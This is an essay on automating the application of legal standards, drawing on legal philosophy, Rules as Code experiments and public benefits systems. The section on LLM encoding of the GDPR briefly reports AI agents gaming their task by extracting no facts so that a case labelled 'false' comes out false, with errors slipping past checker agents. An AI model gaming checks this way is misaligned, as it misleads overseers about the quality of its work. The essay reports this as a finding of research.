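# Automated application of legal standards: whether human values survive it, and what human review is for

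## What is a legal standard, and how does it carry values?

The general norms that legal systems use to guide conduct differ in how much they settle in advance. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule because the lawmaker has already fixed its content. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, which leaves part of the evaluation to whoever applies it: first the driver, then perhaps a police officer, and finally perhaps a judge. Much of the law relies on words like "reasonable", "fair" and "good faith". Applying them requires deciding how much one person's interest should count against another's, so they are one of the main ways moral judgment enters ordinary legal decisions.

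Computers now do part of this work. Programs calculate taxes, statistical models score people for risk, and language models can read a file and draft a decision. Whether the moral judgment survives automation, and what a human checker could add, depends on where that judgment was made before. Lawyers and philosophers were debating that question well before anyone tried to automate the work.

### Rules and standards

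German traffic law contains both the standard and the rule from the speed example. Section 3 of the country's road traffic regulations, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), requires drivers to adapt their speed to the road, traffic, visibility and weather, as well as to their own abilities, the vehicle and its load. The same section caps speed in built-up areas at 50 km/h, even in the best conditions. A driver doing 48 km/h on ice past a school gate has kept to the limit but has very probably broken the duty to adapt their speed. A camera can enforce the limit, but enforcing the duty requires somebody to look at the road and judge how much danger is acceptable for the sake of getting somewhere. The lawmaker made that judgment once, for everybody, when setting the limit.

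In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules usually cost more to make, since someone has to study streets and stopping distances before setting a speed limit of 50. Standards cost more to use, because the driver must work out what the law requires and a court must later work it out again. Kaplow argued that people's conduct is more likely to reflect a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

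Kaplow distinguished when a law's content is set from how precise that content is, and restated the point in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A rule can be crude or minutely detailed, and so can the content that a court gives to a standard. Lawmakers often attach a long list of factors to a standard. It is therefore still a standard if nobody has fixed in advance how the factors combine, even though the list can make it look like a rule.

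### Open texture, and Fuller's reply

Even rules require some evaluation, because lawmakers write them in words. The German cap applies to "motor vehicles", and someone has to decide what counts as one. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes are less clear. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning, without which people could not communicate at all, and a surrounding "penumbra" of cases that share some features with the standard one but lack others. Deduction cannot settle cases in the penumbra because the facts do not come already classified, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding" whether the word covers them.

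Hart thought that some idea of what the law ought to be makes one such decision better than another. But he warned against assuming that this "ought" must be a moral one. The values that enter a legal decision may be those of the scheme under which the official works, and that scheme may be a bad one.

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart adopted the term "open texture" for this uncertainty at the edge of a rule and gave a deeper reason for it than the looseness of language. Lawmakers cannot know all the combinations of fact that the future will bring, so their aims are partly indeterminate too. Whoever banned vehicles from the park had decided that quiet was worth excluding cars and buses, but not whether it was worth disappointing a child with an electric toy car, because that question had not come up. When it does, the person who answers it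 makes the rule's aim more definite. More exact wording would not have helped, because the lawmakers had not yet made that choice. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes a similar argument against statutes written for particular technologies, "bespoke but brittle rules" that commit legislators to answers before the questions have settled.

One can avoid making such choices later by fixing the meaning of the word now, for example by deciding that anything with an engine and wheels is a vehicle, whatever the consequences. Hart called this attitude formalism and considered it a vice. It provides certainty, but it settles future cases "in the dark". Hart thought every legal system compromises between the need for rules that people can safely apply to themselves and the need to leave some questions open until a real case raises them.

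Lawmakers use standards when they know from the start that cases will vary too much for a fixed rule. Hart's examples include a "fair rate" for an industry to charge, a "safe system" of work, and the duty of reasonable care in the law of negligence. Reasonable care means taking precautions that avert substantial harm without sacrificing too much else that people have reason to want. Hart observed that stopping, looking and listening at a crossing sacrifices almost nothing, unless the driver has a man bleeding to death in the car. A rule against killing does not need this kind of balancing because few circumstances outweigh a death, and lawmakers can list them as exceptions. The difference between rules and standards is one of degree, since some cases under a standard are clear (an extortionate price is not a fair rate) and some cases under a rule are doubtful.

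The Harvard law professor Lon Fuller thought Hart had conceded too little. His reply, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), accepted that some cases are easy but denied that the meaning of a word makes them so. He argued that we exclude the noisy car "without thinking" because it goes against any purpose the park rule might have, such as quiet or pedestrian safety. Fuller then asked about a group of patriots who want to mount a fully working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. As Schauer pointed out in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Fuller meant the truck as an attack on the idea that language fixes a core at all, rather than as one more doubtful case for the penumbra.

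Fuller's other example is, to my mind, the more awkward of the two for Hart.

Fuller imagined a statute that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a late train, and a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fines the second man and releases the passenger has been unfaithful to the law. Most readers will feel that the judge has understood the law. The plain meaning of the words still matters, though, since the passenger's case is a puzzle only because the passenger was asleep.

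The disagreement between Hart and Fuller may make little practical difference to a judge, who can consult both the word and the purpose, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to divide the work between a machine and a person. If Hart was right, a machine could decide the core cases that the words identify and leave the doubtful ones to a person. But the words do not reliably identify those core cases if Fuller was right, because only someone who understands what the rule is for will notice that the truck on the pedestal is a hard case. A program that has classified the truck as a "vehicle" will treat it as an easy case, like a bus.

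### Equity

Book 5 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* offers an older account of what to do when a rule clearly covers a case but gives the wrong result. Aristotle observed that all law is universal, but that no universal statement is correct about some matters. The legislator therefore enacts what holds for the most part, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle attributed these errors to the variety of practical life and blamed neither the law nor the legislator. Equity corrects the law where its generality makes it fail, by supplying what the legislator would have said if present and would have enacted if they had known of the case. Aristotle compared this to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bends to the shape of the stone.

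If Hart's bleeding man is in a car travelling at 70 km/h through an empty town at night, the driver has broken the 50 km/h limit on any reading of the words. The rule's open texture therefore cannot excuse the driver, but equity might. Equity brings evaluation back into the application of a rule from which the lawmaker had apparently removed it. Aristotle tied this correction to the legislator's own aims, so it is narrower than a licence to follow one's sympathies. He considered the equitable better than legal justice but not better than justice itself.

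### Where values sit

The places where law holds values include purpose, fairness in the individual case, procedure, and constitutional limits. A change that protects one of these four can damage another. A traffic stop in Montana involved all four.

One morning in March 1996, a Montana highway patrolman followed Rudy Stanko's new Camaro for about eight miles on a dry, almost empty road. Stanko drove at a steady 85 miles per hour, and the patrolman gave him a ticket. Montana had no numerical speed limit during the day. The Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1997) required a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper under the conditions", taking into account traffic, brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the grade, width and surface of the road, and the view ahead.

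The statute stated its purpose, which was to keep drivers from unreasonably endangering other people's lives or property. According to the Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the officer identified nothing unsafe in Stanko's driving apart from his speed. Fairness in his case depended on the details: the tires looked new and the brakes were good, but the road was narrow, with hills, curves and an occasional frost heave. Officers and courts can consider such details directly when they apply a standard, but under a numerical limit they can do so only through an exception or through equity.

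Stanko had two jury trials, both ending in conviction, and then an appeal in which the judges questioned the state's Attorney General and gave written reasons for their decision. Procedures such as hearings, written reasons and appeals help to catch mistakes. They also have value whatever the result, because the accused can reply and learn why the case went as it did.

The court struck down the speed provision as too vague under the due process clause of Montana's constitution, which requires that people have fair notice of what is criminal and that the law restrain arbitrary enforcement. When a judge asked what speed would certainly be lawful for a new car on a clear, dry interstate with light traffic, the Attorney General could not name one. About 190 officers on the road each used their own judgment, and the statute gave them no guidance on how to weigh its factors against each other.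 The vote was four to three, as Deseret News reported in *Montana's speed law too vague, court says* (1998). Montana then replaced the standard with a rule, a limit of 75 miles per hour on interstates, according to Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*.

The ruling concerned criminal punishment for speed alone, and the court left the offences of reckless and careless driving in place, so it does not condemn standards in general. But it does suggest that rules, as well as standards, can carry values. Under a fixed rule, Montana's drivers got less attention to their circumstances, but they gained clearer notice of what was illegal and some protection from the temper of whichever officer was on duty. Automation can bring a similar trade-off.

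### Three kinds of system

Hand-coded rules are the oldest of the systems that now apply law. Encoding means turning a legal text into instructions that a computer can execute. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) describes the basic unit as a set of conditions paired with a conclusion, which can then serve as a condition for another conclusion. For example, a signed contract makes someone an employee, and being an employee gives that person access to the office. For the speed limit, the program takes a measured speed of 63 km/h and a location in a built-up area, and returns a violation of 13 km/h. Wiles argues that tax software works well because its inputs and outputs are mostly numbers, the reasoning is mostly arithmetic and the facts are already in digital form. Illegal results come mostly from people manipulating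 how real events are assigned to accounting categories before the calculation begins. "Reasonable speed" has no such ready input. Either a programmer sets thresholds for it, which in Kaplow's terms makes it a rule, or a person decides what is reasonable and the program only applies that answer.

A statistical score is a number, often an estimated probability, that a model calculates from the recorded features of a case. Developers fit the model to records of past cases. Given the traffic, road width, weather and a car's speed, for example, a model might estimate the chance of a crash on that stretch at one in ten thousand. The model would supply the weights that the Montana statute lacked, but they would come from the data, not the legislature. To reach a legal conclusion, somebody still has to decide what level of risk is unreasonable, often by setting a cut-off.

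A user can give a language model the statute, the officer's report and the driver's account, and get back a conclusion with reasons, in much the form a judge would use. Of the three kinds of system, only language models appear to apply a standard as a standard, because no one has to translate "reasonable" into numbers first. Wiles grants that they are fluent with legal text but describes their interpretation of it as opaque, and adds that human interpretation is opaque too. The stated reasons are part of the model's output and may not report what produced the conclusion.

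Under any of these systems, the values that applied law expresses may change even though the statute stays the same. Such a change is value drift if it was not made by anyone with authority to change the law. Detecting it requires a baseline, such as the statute's enacted purpose or officials' past practice, and people may dispute which baseline to use. Human review is any examination of an automated output by a person, before or after the output takes effect, whatever the reason for involving a person.

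## What changes when a legal text is turned into code?

A speed-limit program is easy to describe because lawmakers have already reduced the law to a number and a place. Most statutes are not written that way, so the people who encode them have to put them into that form. A loose international movement called Rules as Code promotes this work. Some of its projects convert existing statutes, while others draft the legal text and a machine-readable version together. Supporters hope this will make official decisions more predictable and easier to trace, and make the law easier for the public to use.

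People who turn a legal text into code make legal choices at every stage. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) records those choices in unusual detail. Three research assistants with legal training separately encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act 1968, and the researchers compared the results.

### From a statute to a program

Someone first has to decide which text to encode. Witt and colleagues began with four exceptions to copyright, which permit "fair dealing" with another person's work for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. They told the coders to assume that copyright existed in the work and to leave out the case law. This kept the job small enough for the 7.5 hours each coder had. But Australian courts settle what a statute means, so a program built from the sections alone omits part of the law a judge applies. Sections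 also depend on definitions elsewhere in the Act and sometimes on other statutes, and a coder who handles only one section may miss those links.

The coder then breaks the text into conditions. The experiment used Turnip, a programming language designed for legal rules. Most conditions in Turnip are statements that can only be true or false.

Coders had room to encode the exception for "research or study" differently. One coder wrote a single condition, that the purpose is research or study. Another split the same part of the Act into at least eight conditions, separating research from study, and works produced for a course from works produced by a person lecturing or teaching in it. Witt and colleagues thought the finer version was closer to the law, because an Australian court had considered "research" and "study" separately. Since either purpose is enough for the exception, the two versions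 might often give the same result. But a person may answer one broad question more loosely than two narrow ones.

To reconcile the versions, the researchers suggested a linking rule under which the purpose is research or study if any of the eight conditions is true. Read literally, this changes the law, because all eight conditions describe where a work came from, for instance that a lecturer produced it for a course, whereas the exception depends on why somebody is using the work now. A publisher who reprinted a lecturer's course notes for profit would meet that condition. The publisher might still fail the separate requirement of fairness, but the purpose test would no longer exclude the use. Witt and colleagues warn that restructuring a rule to suit the programming language can change its meaning by accident, and their own linking rule looks like an example.

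Some legal phrases can't be marked true or false in advance. The Act refers to "sufficient acknowledgment" of a work and to "the ordinary course of a business". The coders turned such phrases into ordinary conditions, but added an asterisk to the description to show that a person must decide whether the condition holds. In a sense the standard survives, because the program needs a person to answer yes or no. But the program doesn't require that person to read the cases or give reasons.

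Coders can also encode the same exception in different ways. In Turnip, a rule's conclusion holds unless a stronger rule defeats it, and the coder has to specify which rule is stronger. For example, the Act gives the owner of copyright in a literary work, "other than a computer program", the exclusive right to rent out sound recordings of it commercially. One coder made "not a computer program" a condition of having the right. Another wrote the right as a general rule, added a contrary rule for computer programs, and ranked the contrary rule higher.

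Witt and colleagues count both versions as technically sound. Both give the same answer once somebody has classified the work, but they can give different answers when nobody has. Depending on how the language treats missing facts, the first version may withhold the right until someone shows that the work is not a program, while the second grants it until someone shows that it is. Choosing between the versions can therefore set the burden of proof, which can decide a case, and a coder can easily make that choice while thinking only about neat syntax.

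A coder can also miss the legal effect of a single word. The Act lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use for research or study is fair. "Shall" makes considering them a duty, but one of the three coders wrote them as ordinary statements. The coders who marked them as obligations encoded only the duty to consider each matter. That leaves open how to weigh the matters against each other, which is most of the evaluation, as Kaplow's point about lists of factors would suggest.

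Finally, the team tests the program by writing sample cases, deciding the right answer to each, and checking whether the program returns it. Deciding the right answers again requires the team to interpret the law. Past judgments help, but Australian courts cannot advise in advance on what a statute means, because the constitution allows them to rule only where an immediate right, duty or liability is at stake. A team that encodes a new provision therefore has to predict how a court would read it and test the program against that prediction. Witt and colleagues ran only preliminary tests, using a selection of decided cases.

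### How far the coders agreed

In the first week the three coders had no contact. At the start of the second week they met online for two hours to agree on a list of key terms, then separately encoded three different sections of the Act. The researchers measured how many conditions each pair of coders shared, relative to the average number the two had written, and did the same for whole rules. They repeated the comparison after cleaning the files by hand: making name formats consistent, removing words such as "the", putting verbs in the present tense and repairing rules that would not run.

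| Average similarity between coders | Week 1 | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Conditions, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Whole rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Whole rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The zero overstates how much the coders disagreed, because the comparison matched strings of text and gave no score to two coders who meant the same thing but named it differently. A coder could also write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two. The coders also differed in how finely they divided the text. For the same four sections, one wrote 106 conditions and another wrote 47. Cleaning removed much of this variation, but the similarity of whole rules stayed below 40% even after the coders had agreed on their terms and the researchers had tidied the files. Spelling is therefore a less likely explanation for the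 differences that remained.

Witt and colleagues warn against generalising from three people and note that there is no accepted benchmark for similarity. They also say the two weeks are not directly comparable, because the coders worked on different sections. The later sections may have been easier to encode alike. High agreement also doesn't show that the coding is accurate, since three coders who settle on the same wrong definition at a meeting will still score very well.

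In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested the common recommendation to add a lawyer to the team. Fifteen teams turned part of the US Bankruptcy Code into software that tells members of the public how the law applies to them. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave incorrect advice and presented the law as stricter than it is, and the participants did not notice the errors.

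The legal experts were students working to a short timetable, so experienced lawyers might do better. But the direction of the errors is worrying. Carelessness alone would probably have made some tools too harsh and others too lenient. Instead, the errors consistently leaned towards severity, which changes the balance the legislature struck between debtors and creditors, though nobody on the teams intended this.

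### One speed limit, 52 programs

Copyright exceptions are full of standards, so it is not very surprising that people encode them differently, but a speed limit is about as plain as a legal rule gets. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits, as Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reported. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the programmers as third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They had two weeks to write programs that would issue mock tickets, using speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and the limits on its route. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law". Others worked from a written specification that a computer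 scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy.

All the programs processed the same commute of about an hour. The number of tickets they issued ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, an article on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog.

Traffic law had never needed to settle how many offences a driver commits by staying above the limit for ten minutes, because an officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket. Because their sensor took readings continuously, the programmers had to decide whether each reading was a separate offence or a run of readings counted as one, and whether a longer run was more serious. They also had to decide whether to tolerate slight speeding, as the police usually do. On hills the car went over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly at it, so a program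 with no tolerance would have punished a driver who was trying to comply.

Lawmakers had never had to choose between one ticket and several hundred, just as Hart's lawmakers had never thought about the toy car. The students' lack of legal training probably widened the spread of results, but training could not have given them an answer that the law did not contain. A specification can provide that answer, and the researchers recommended that a body with authority over the law write it. Otherwise, the programmer makes policy by default. After the experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their programs. All said no except one, who would accept it if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

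In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) traced the difficulty to the need for people to make all of a program's decisions about context in advance. A police officer who sees a hill can take it into account, but a program can do so only if its programmer thought of hills beforehand. Some designers do anticipate such circumstances. Red-light cameras, for example, often allow a grace period of one or two tenths of a second. But that leniency is as fixed as the rule itself, and it covers only the situation that somebody foresaw.

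Encoding turns standards into rules, in Kaplow's sense, and it can similarly limit whatever flexibility officials had in enforcing existing rules.

### Baseball's strike zone

The students had two weeks, but Major League Baseball, the top professional league in North America, spent seven years automating one rule. When a batter does not swing at a pitch, the umpire must call it a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it did not. The rulebook defines the zone as the space over home plate between a point just below the batter's kneecap and the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the uniform pants, measured when the batter is ready to swing. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) studies how the league turned this definition into a system of cameras and ball-tracking software, first tried in 2019. The researchers interviewed seven league executives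 and eleven fans, and watched the system in use.

One of the main difficulties was deciding which zone the system should enforce. The rulebook defines the zone but also makes the umpire's judgment final, so the zone players knew combined the written definition with umpires' habits. When the league brought the system into major league games in 2025, during spring training and the All-Star Game, the system enforced a flat rectangle scaled to each batter's height instead of the rulebook zone, which is a solid shape fitted to the batter's stance. Fans still praised the system for making "correct" calls.

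The league also had to decide how much to automate. In one format that it tested, the system called every pitch and relayed the call to the umpire through an earpiece. In another, umpires called every pitch and a team could challenge a call, in which case the system decided. A team could go on challenging until it had lost two challenges. The league surveyed players, coaches and fans in 2024:

| Preferred format | Players and coaches | Fans |
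|---|---|---|
| Umpires, with challenges decided by the system | 54% | 47% |
| Umpires only | 38% | 30% |
| System calls every pitch | 8% | 23% |

Both groups preferred no machine to one that makes every call. We cannot tell why from the percentages, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that people want only the most exact application of the rule. Wang and colleagues found that four concerns shaped the design: technical feasibility, the league's economic interests, the integrity and stability of the game, and gamesmanship. The league adopted the challenge format for all regular-season games in 2026.

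Wang and colleagues conclude that it is better to regard such a system as the rule itself than as an approximation of it, and to judge it partly by how people experience it. This makes good sense for a sport, because the league controls the rulebook and can enforce whatever strike zone it likes. A welfare office or a police force cannot rewrite the statute it encodes. If its program departs from the text as far as baseball's does, officials have changed the law without authority, even if everyone involved is happy with the result. That would be value drift relative to the enacted text, though the same program might show no drift relative to officials' past practice, or even be a more faithful version of what people were used to.

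### When AI writes the code

Language models can now do much of the drafting. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) used them to encode articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. One AI agent wrote a short scenario ending in a yes-or-no legal question, a tree of conditions and exceptions representing the relevant article, and a list of facts from the scenario. A simple program then applied the tree to the facts. Four other agents scored the first agent's work on the realism of the scenario, the form of the rules, the logic and the law. The first agent revised its work using their comments until the average score passed a threshold, initially 70 out of 100.

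From the 400 samples that passed, six people with experience in both AI and legal reasoning chose 120 that seemed especially clear and sorted them into good and bad cases. A legal expert then reviewed the cases. The agents did well with rights that depend on a short list of conditions, such as the right to move one's data to another company. They did worse with absolute rights, duties that people breach by failing to act, and obligations that vary with the level of risk.

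In one of the bad cases, a manufacturer hires an occupational health provider to examine its machine operators, then asks for the underlying medical data, including anxiety scores and medication use, for its human resources department. The GDPR permits health professionals to process such data for occupational medicine. The agents had encoded the whole health programme as a single activity, so the provider's permission also covered the employer, and the program classified the employer's use as lawful. Each step followed logically from the one before, but the rules did not distinguish between the two organisations, and the agents that checked the sample had let this error through.

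In another case, a customer wants to take her data to a competing company. The agents had treated the data as hers only if her identity was verified, so if the check was incomplete, the program concluded that she had no right to the data. In law, she has the right and only has to wait for the check before the company hands the data over. In a third case, the question was whether a company could lawfully start using a pre-ticked consent box, but the agents had mostly extracted facts about its existing design, which complied with the law. The researchers also saw agents game the task. For example, an agent could extract no facts so that a case labelled "false" would come out false.

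Nguyen and colleagues give no error rate, and each of the six reviewers looked at different cases, so we can't tell from their work how common such mistakes are or how reliably people catch them. Stronger models will probably make fewer, but these errors passed four automated checks, in samples that people had picked for their clarity. Checking the code for consistency makes such errors hard to find because the code is consistent. Finding them takes someone who knows why the law lets a worker's doctor, but not their employer, see their anxiety score. This is close to what Fuller said about knowing what a rule is for.

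The agents' encodings tended to be too permissive, whereas the bankruptcy teams' were too strict. But in both studies, the errors often harmed the people the law was meant to protect, who were debtors in bankruptcy and workers or customers under data protection law. It would be worth looking for this pattern in other research, since two small studies cannot establish it.

### Does code merge making law with applying it?

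*Code-Driven Law* (2020), by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, gives a more general account of what encoding changes. When a parliament enacts a statute as text, other people still have to interpret it and apply it to particular cases. Different institutions do these things at different times, so anyone affected has a chance to argue for another reading before the law takes effect on them. Hildebrandt argues that code merges enactment, interpretation and application. A programmer who counts every sensor reading as an offence has interpreted the speed limit and, in the same line of code, settled how many tickets each future driver will get. That interpretation then stays fixed unless somebody changes the code.

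Supporters of Rules as Code can reply that encoding makes interpretation more visible. Someone encoding a vague provision is more likely than a reader to notice that it requires a choice. Witt and colleagues' team, for instance, came across a cross-reference to "the first-mentioned work" and had to work backwards through the section to find out which works it meant. A team that keeps its code and comments in a shared repository also leaves a record of how it read the law, which others can criticise. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a language built for the French tax code and designed to follow the law section by section and clause by clause. A tax lawyer who thinks the program misreads a clause should at least be able to find the relevant code. Programmers can also revise code, perhaps faster than a parliament can amend a statute.

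The reply counters the idea that code must conceal the choices behind it. Whether code conceals them depends on who can see it and whether they look. The participants in Escher and colleagues' study wrote their own code and still did not see what was wrong with it. At the conference where Shay and colleagues presented their experiment, the discussant Harry Surden pointed out that the tax program TurboTax involves many judgments, which the US tax authority accepts more or less without question.

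Being able to revise the code is a weaker answer, because a revision comes too late for people whose cases the program has already decided. A judge who doubts the usual reading of a statute can depart from it in the case at hand. If a program has ticketed a driver for every sensor reading, the driver needs an official who can cancel the tickets, not just a corrected program next year.

But the merger Hildebrandt describes is a matter of degree, and designers have some control over it. It is nearly complete in a program that issues and posts its own speeding tickets. It is much less complete in the Australian copyright code, where the coders used asterisks to leave the interpretation of "sufficient acknowledgment" to whoever handles the case.

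## Who exercises discretion once a system applies the law?

The people who handle individual cases have long had more power than the statutes suggest. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about teachers, police officers and welfare workers, who deal directly with the public. They have too many cases, too little time and instructions that never cover everything, so they develop routines to get through the work. Lipsky argued that these routines, taken together, are the policy the public receives. For example, a legislature may promise help in cases of "hardship", but what counts as hardship in a particular town depends on the welfare workers there.

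Computers changed who exercises discretion. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described large public agencies in which the street-level official had disappeared. These agencies first became screen-level offices, where an official still sees the case but works through fields and menus that somebody else designed. They then became system-level agencies, where software handles ordinary cases from start to finish and the key people are system analysts and software designers. Bovens and Zouridis thought that technology had "virtually" perfected the implementation of the law, but they were less sure what would check the discretion of the analysts and designers, or how difficult cases would get a fair hearing.

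### One claim, followed through the system

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron gives the example of a sixty-year-old woman in Colorado who receives food stamps and tells a welfare worker that she has lost her apartment. She stayed with her sister for two weeks and now lives on the street. Federal law allows homeless recipients extra deductions from their income, which can increase their food stamps. A person staying temporarily in someone else's home still counts as homeless for up to 90 days. The worker enters her details into the Colorado Benefits Management System. The program does not classify her as homeless, and the worker accepts the result.

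The worker had to pick from a list of living situations, and whoever wrote that list had already made a choice. The program also required the worker to enter whether the woman was a "beggar", although neither federal nor state policy called for this. A missing option can do more harm than an insulting one. In 2005, Florida's online benefits form had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf. State law entitled these relatives to apply, but the form was the only way to do so, and no worker could override it.

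The program also needs a source for its facts. In Citron's example the worker supplies them, but another agency might take the woman's address from an existing database, which would still list her as having an apartment. Someone has to decide which record prevails, and how closely two records must match before the program treats them as the same person. A federal system for finding parents who owe child support once attributed a $206,000 debt to the wrong man, who needed more than two months and an attorney to convince officials of the mistake.

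A programmer has to interpret even a seemingly plain rule like Congress's 90-day threshold. If the woman stays with her sister for 50 days, sleeps outside for a week and then goes back for another 50, the programmer has to decide whether to add the two stays together. The students who automated speed limits had the same problem with runs of sensor readings.

If the worker leaves a field blank, the program's default can be to treat the woman as housed until she shows otherwise, or as homeless until somebody checks. According to a class action that Citron cites, California's benefits program cancelled the health coverage of more than 5,000 people because they had not had an annual review, which no law required.

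Designers also decide which cases go to a person. Florida's system had a worker interview people by telephone and judge whether "hardship" justified extending their cash assistance. Some systems for Medicaid, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, applied the usual limits automatically. If a doctor billed for twelve services and the policy normally covered ten, the system paid for ten without anyone checking whether exceptional circumstances applied. A person considered those circumstances only if the doctor knew to ask for a review afterwards.

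If the agency has a language model read the interview notes, it must also choose how to word the prompt. It could reasonably ask "Has the claimant shown that she is homeless?" or "Could the claimant count as homeless under the 90-day rule?", but the first question puts the burden of proof on the claimant.

The worker at the screen made very few of these choices. The woman cannot find out which choice determined the outcome of her case, or whether the worker misunderstood what she said about her sister.

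### Citron's diagnosis

American administrative law has separate protections for individual decisions and general rules. An agency that takes away one person's benefits usually owes that person notice and a hearing. An agency that makes a rule for thousands of people doesn't owe them hearings, but it must usually publish the proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them. Citron argued that automated systems make both kinds of decision at once without providing the protections of either. If a line of code excludes everyone who has stayed with a relative, it settles the woman's claim and changes the rule for everyone in her position, which is how the merger that Hildebrandt described looks to a claimant.

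Citron argued that a programming mistake can count as a rule even if nobody intended to make policy, because American courts look at what an agency does. One federal appeals court found that an agency had in effect adopted a rule because it had followed a mere policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases. A program that applies the same distorted condition to hundreds of thousands of people is at least as consistent.

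The programmers also lack authority. Congress lets state agencies run the programs, and the agencies hire people to write the software, but nobody in this chain gives the programmers power to alter the policy. The head of an agency also can't supervise changes that are visible only in code. Citron did not think programmers seek this power. They may just prefer questions with yes-or-no answers. For example, federal law limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, subject to six exceptions, which refer to other exceptions, which refer to still others. A programmer under pressure may encode the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

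### Colorado

Colorado launched its benefits system across the state in September 2004, after a pilot of only twenty days in a few counties. By April 2007, according to Citron, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to state law. Some errors gave benefits to people who were not eligible, such as students who worked fewer than the twenty hours a week that federal law required for food stamps.

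The system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong eligibility decisions and benefit calculations. The state's food stamp error rate was about 2.93% before the launch and 7.42% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.48%.

We cannot tell from these rates how much of the increase came from badly encoded rules, since a rushed launch and data entry mistakes would also have raised the rate. The system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so the causes were almost impossible to separate afterwards. But the 900 corrections are good evidence that the encoding was a large part of the problem.

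Citron's diagnosis of who was responsible fits Colorado less well. The state's own programmers wrote the tables of rules, while a private contractor, EDS, built the software that ran them, so outsourcing alone cannot explain the errors. Citron requested the tables and the notes behind them but received only the list of fixes, so she could not establish whether a programmer or a welfare official had thought of the "beggar" question. The rule about cancer patients probably began as a mistake, but newspapers reported it in 2005 and administrators left it in place for about two years, so by then the programmers were hardly the only ones responsible for it.

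Front-line workers also regained discretion by working around the system's errors. They entered fictitious data, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. A worker who enters a false figure so that the program reaches the lawful result is using the kind of practical judgment that Lipsky described. But the entry makes the official record false, and a later reader of the file cannot tell what the worker was trying to do.

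### Do agencies come to prefer policies that are easy to automate?

Citron also claimed that if discretion is expensive to automate, agencies may stop adopting policies that need it, even where there are good reasons for a more nuanced approach. The cost of software would then influence policy before anyone wrote any code, so even encoding the policy without error would not prevent this.

This was mostly a prediction. Citron's one example came from a website coordinator for legal services in Massachusetts, who said that technology specialists had talked officials out of benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. The account is plausible, and such conversations rarely leave a public record, but we cannot judge from one report how common they are.

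Calo and Citron (2020) argued in *The Automated Administrative State* that when agencies buy systems they do not understand, they weaken the case for delegating power to them, beyond any effect on the quality of particular policies. Legislatures delegate power to agencies because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to complicated problems. An agency that buys a system it does not understand gives up both advantages. In a lawsuit over a program that allocated home care in Arkansas, for instance, officials admitted that they did not know how it worked.

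A preference for simple policies can be good, since claimants can understand a simple rule. But the cost of programming a policy has little to do with whether a question needs individual judgment. Language models may ease the pressure to simplify policies, since software can now handle policies that don't consist of yes-or-no questions. Some of that pressure may remain, because software will probably still be easier to test on questions that have one right answer.

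### Can judgment be removed, or only moved?

Coan and Surden, in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), propose a "law of conservation of judgment", which holds that value judgments removed from one part of legal interpretation will turn up in another. They wrote about language models and the US Constitution, but the argument applies to any legal standard.

Coan and Surden start from the premise that the law does not settle hard cases by itself, so deciding them requires a choice between competing values. They take this from the legal realists, American scholars of the 1920s and 1930s who attacked the idea that judges decide cases by deduction. They accept that some laws, such as age limits and filing deadlines, leave a judge very little discretion, but the premise is hard to deny for standards.

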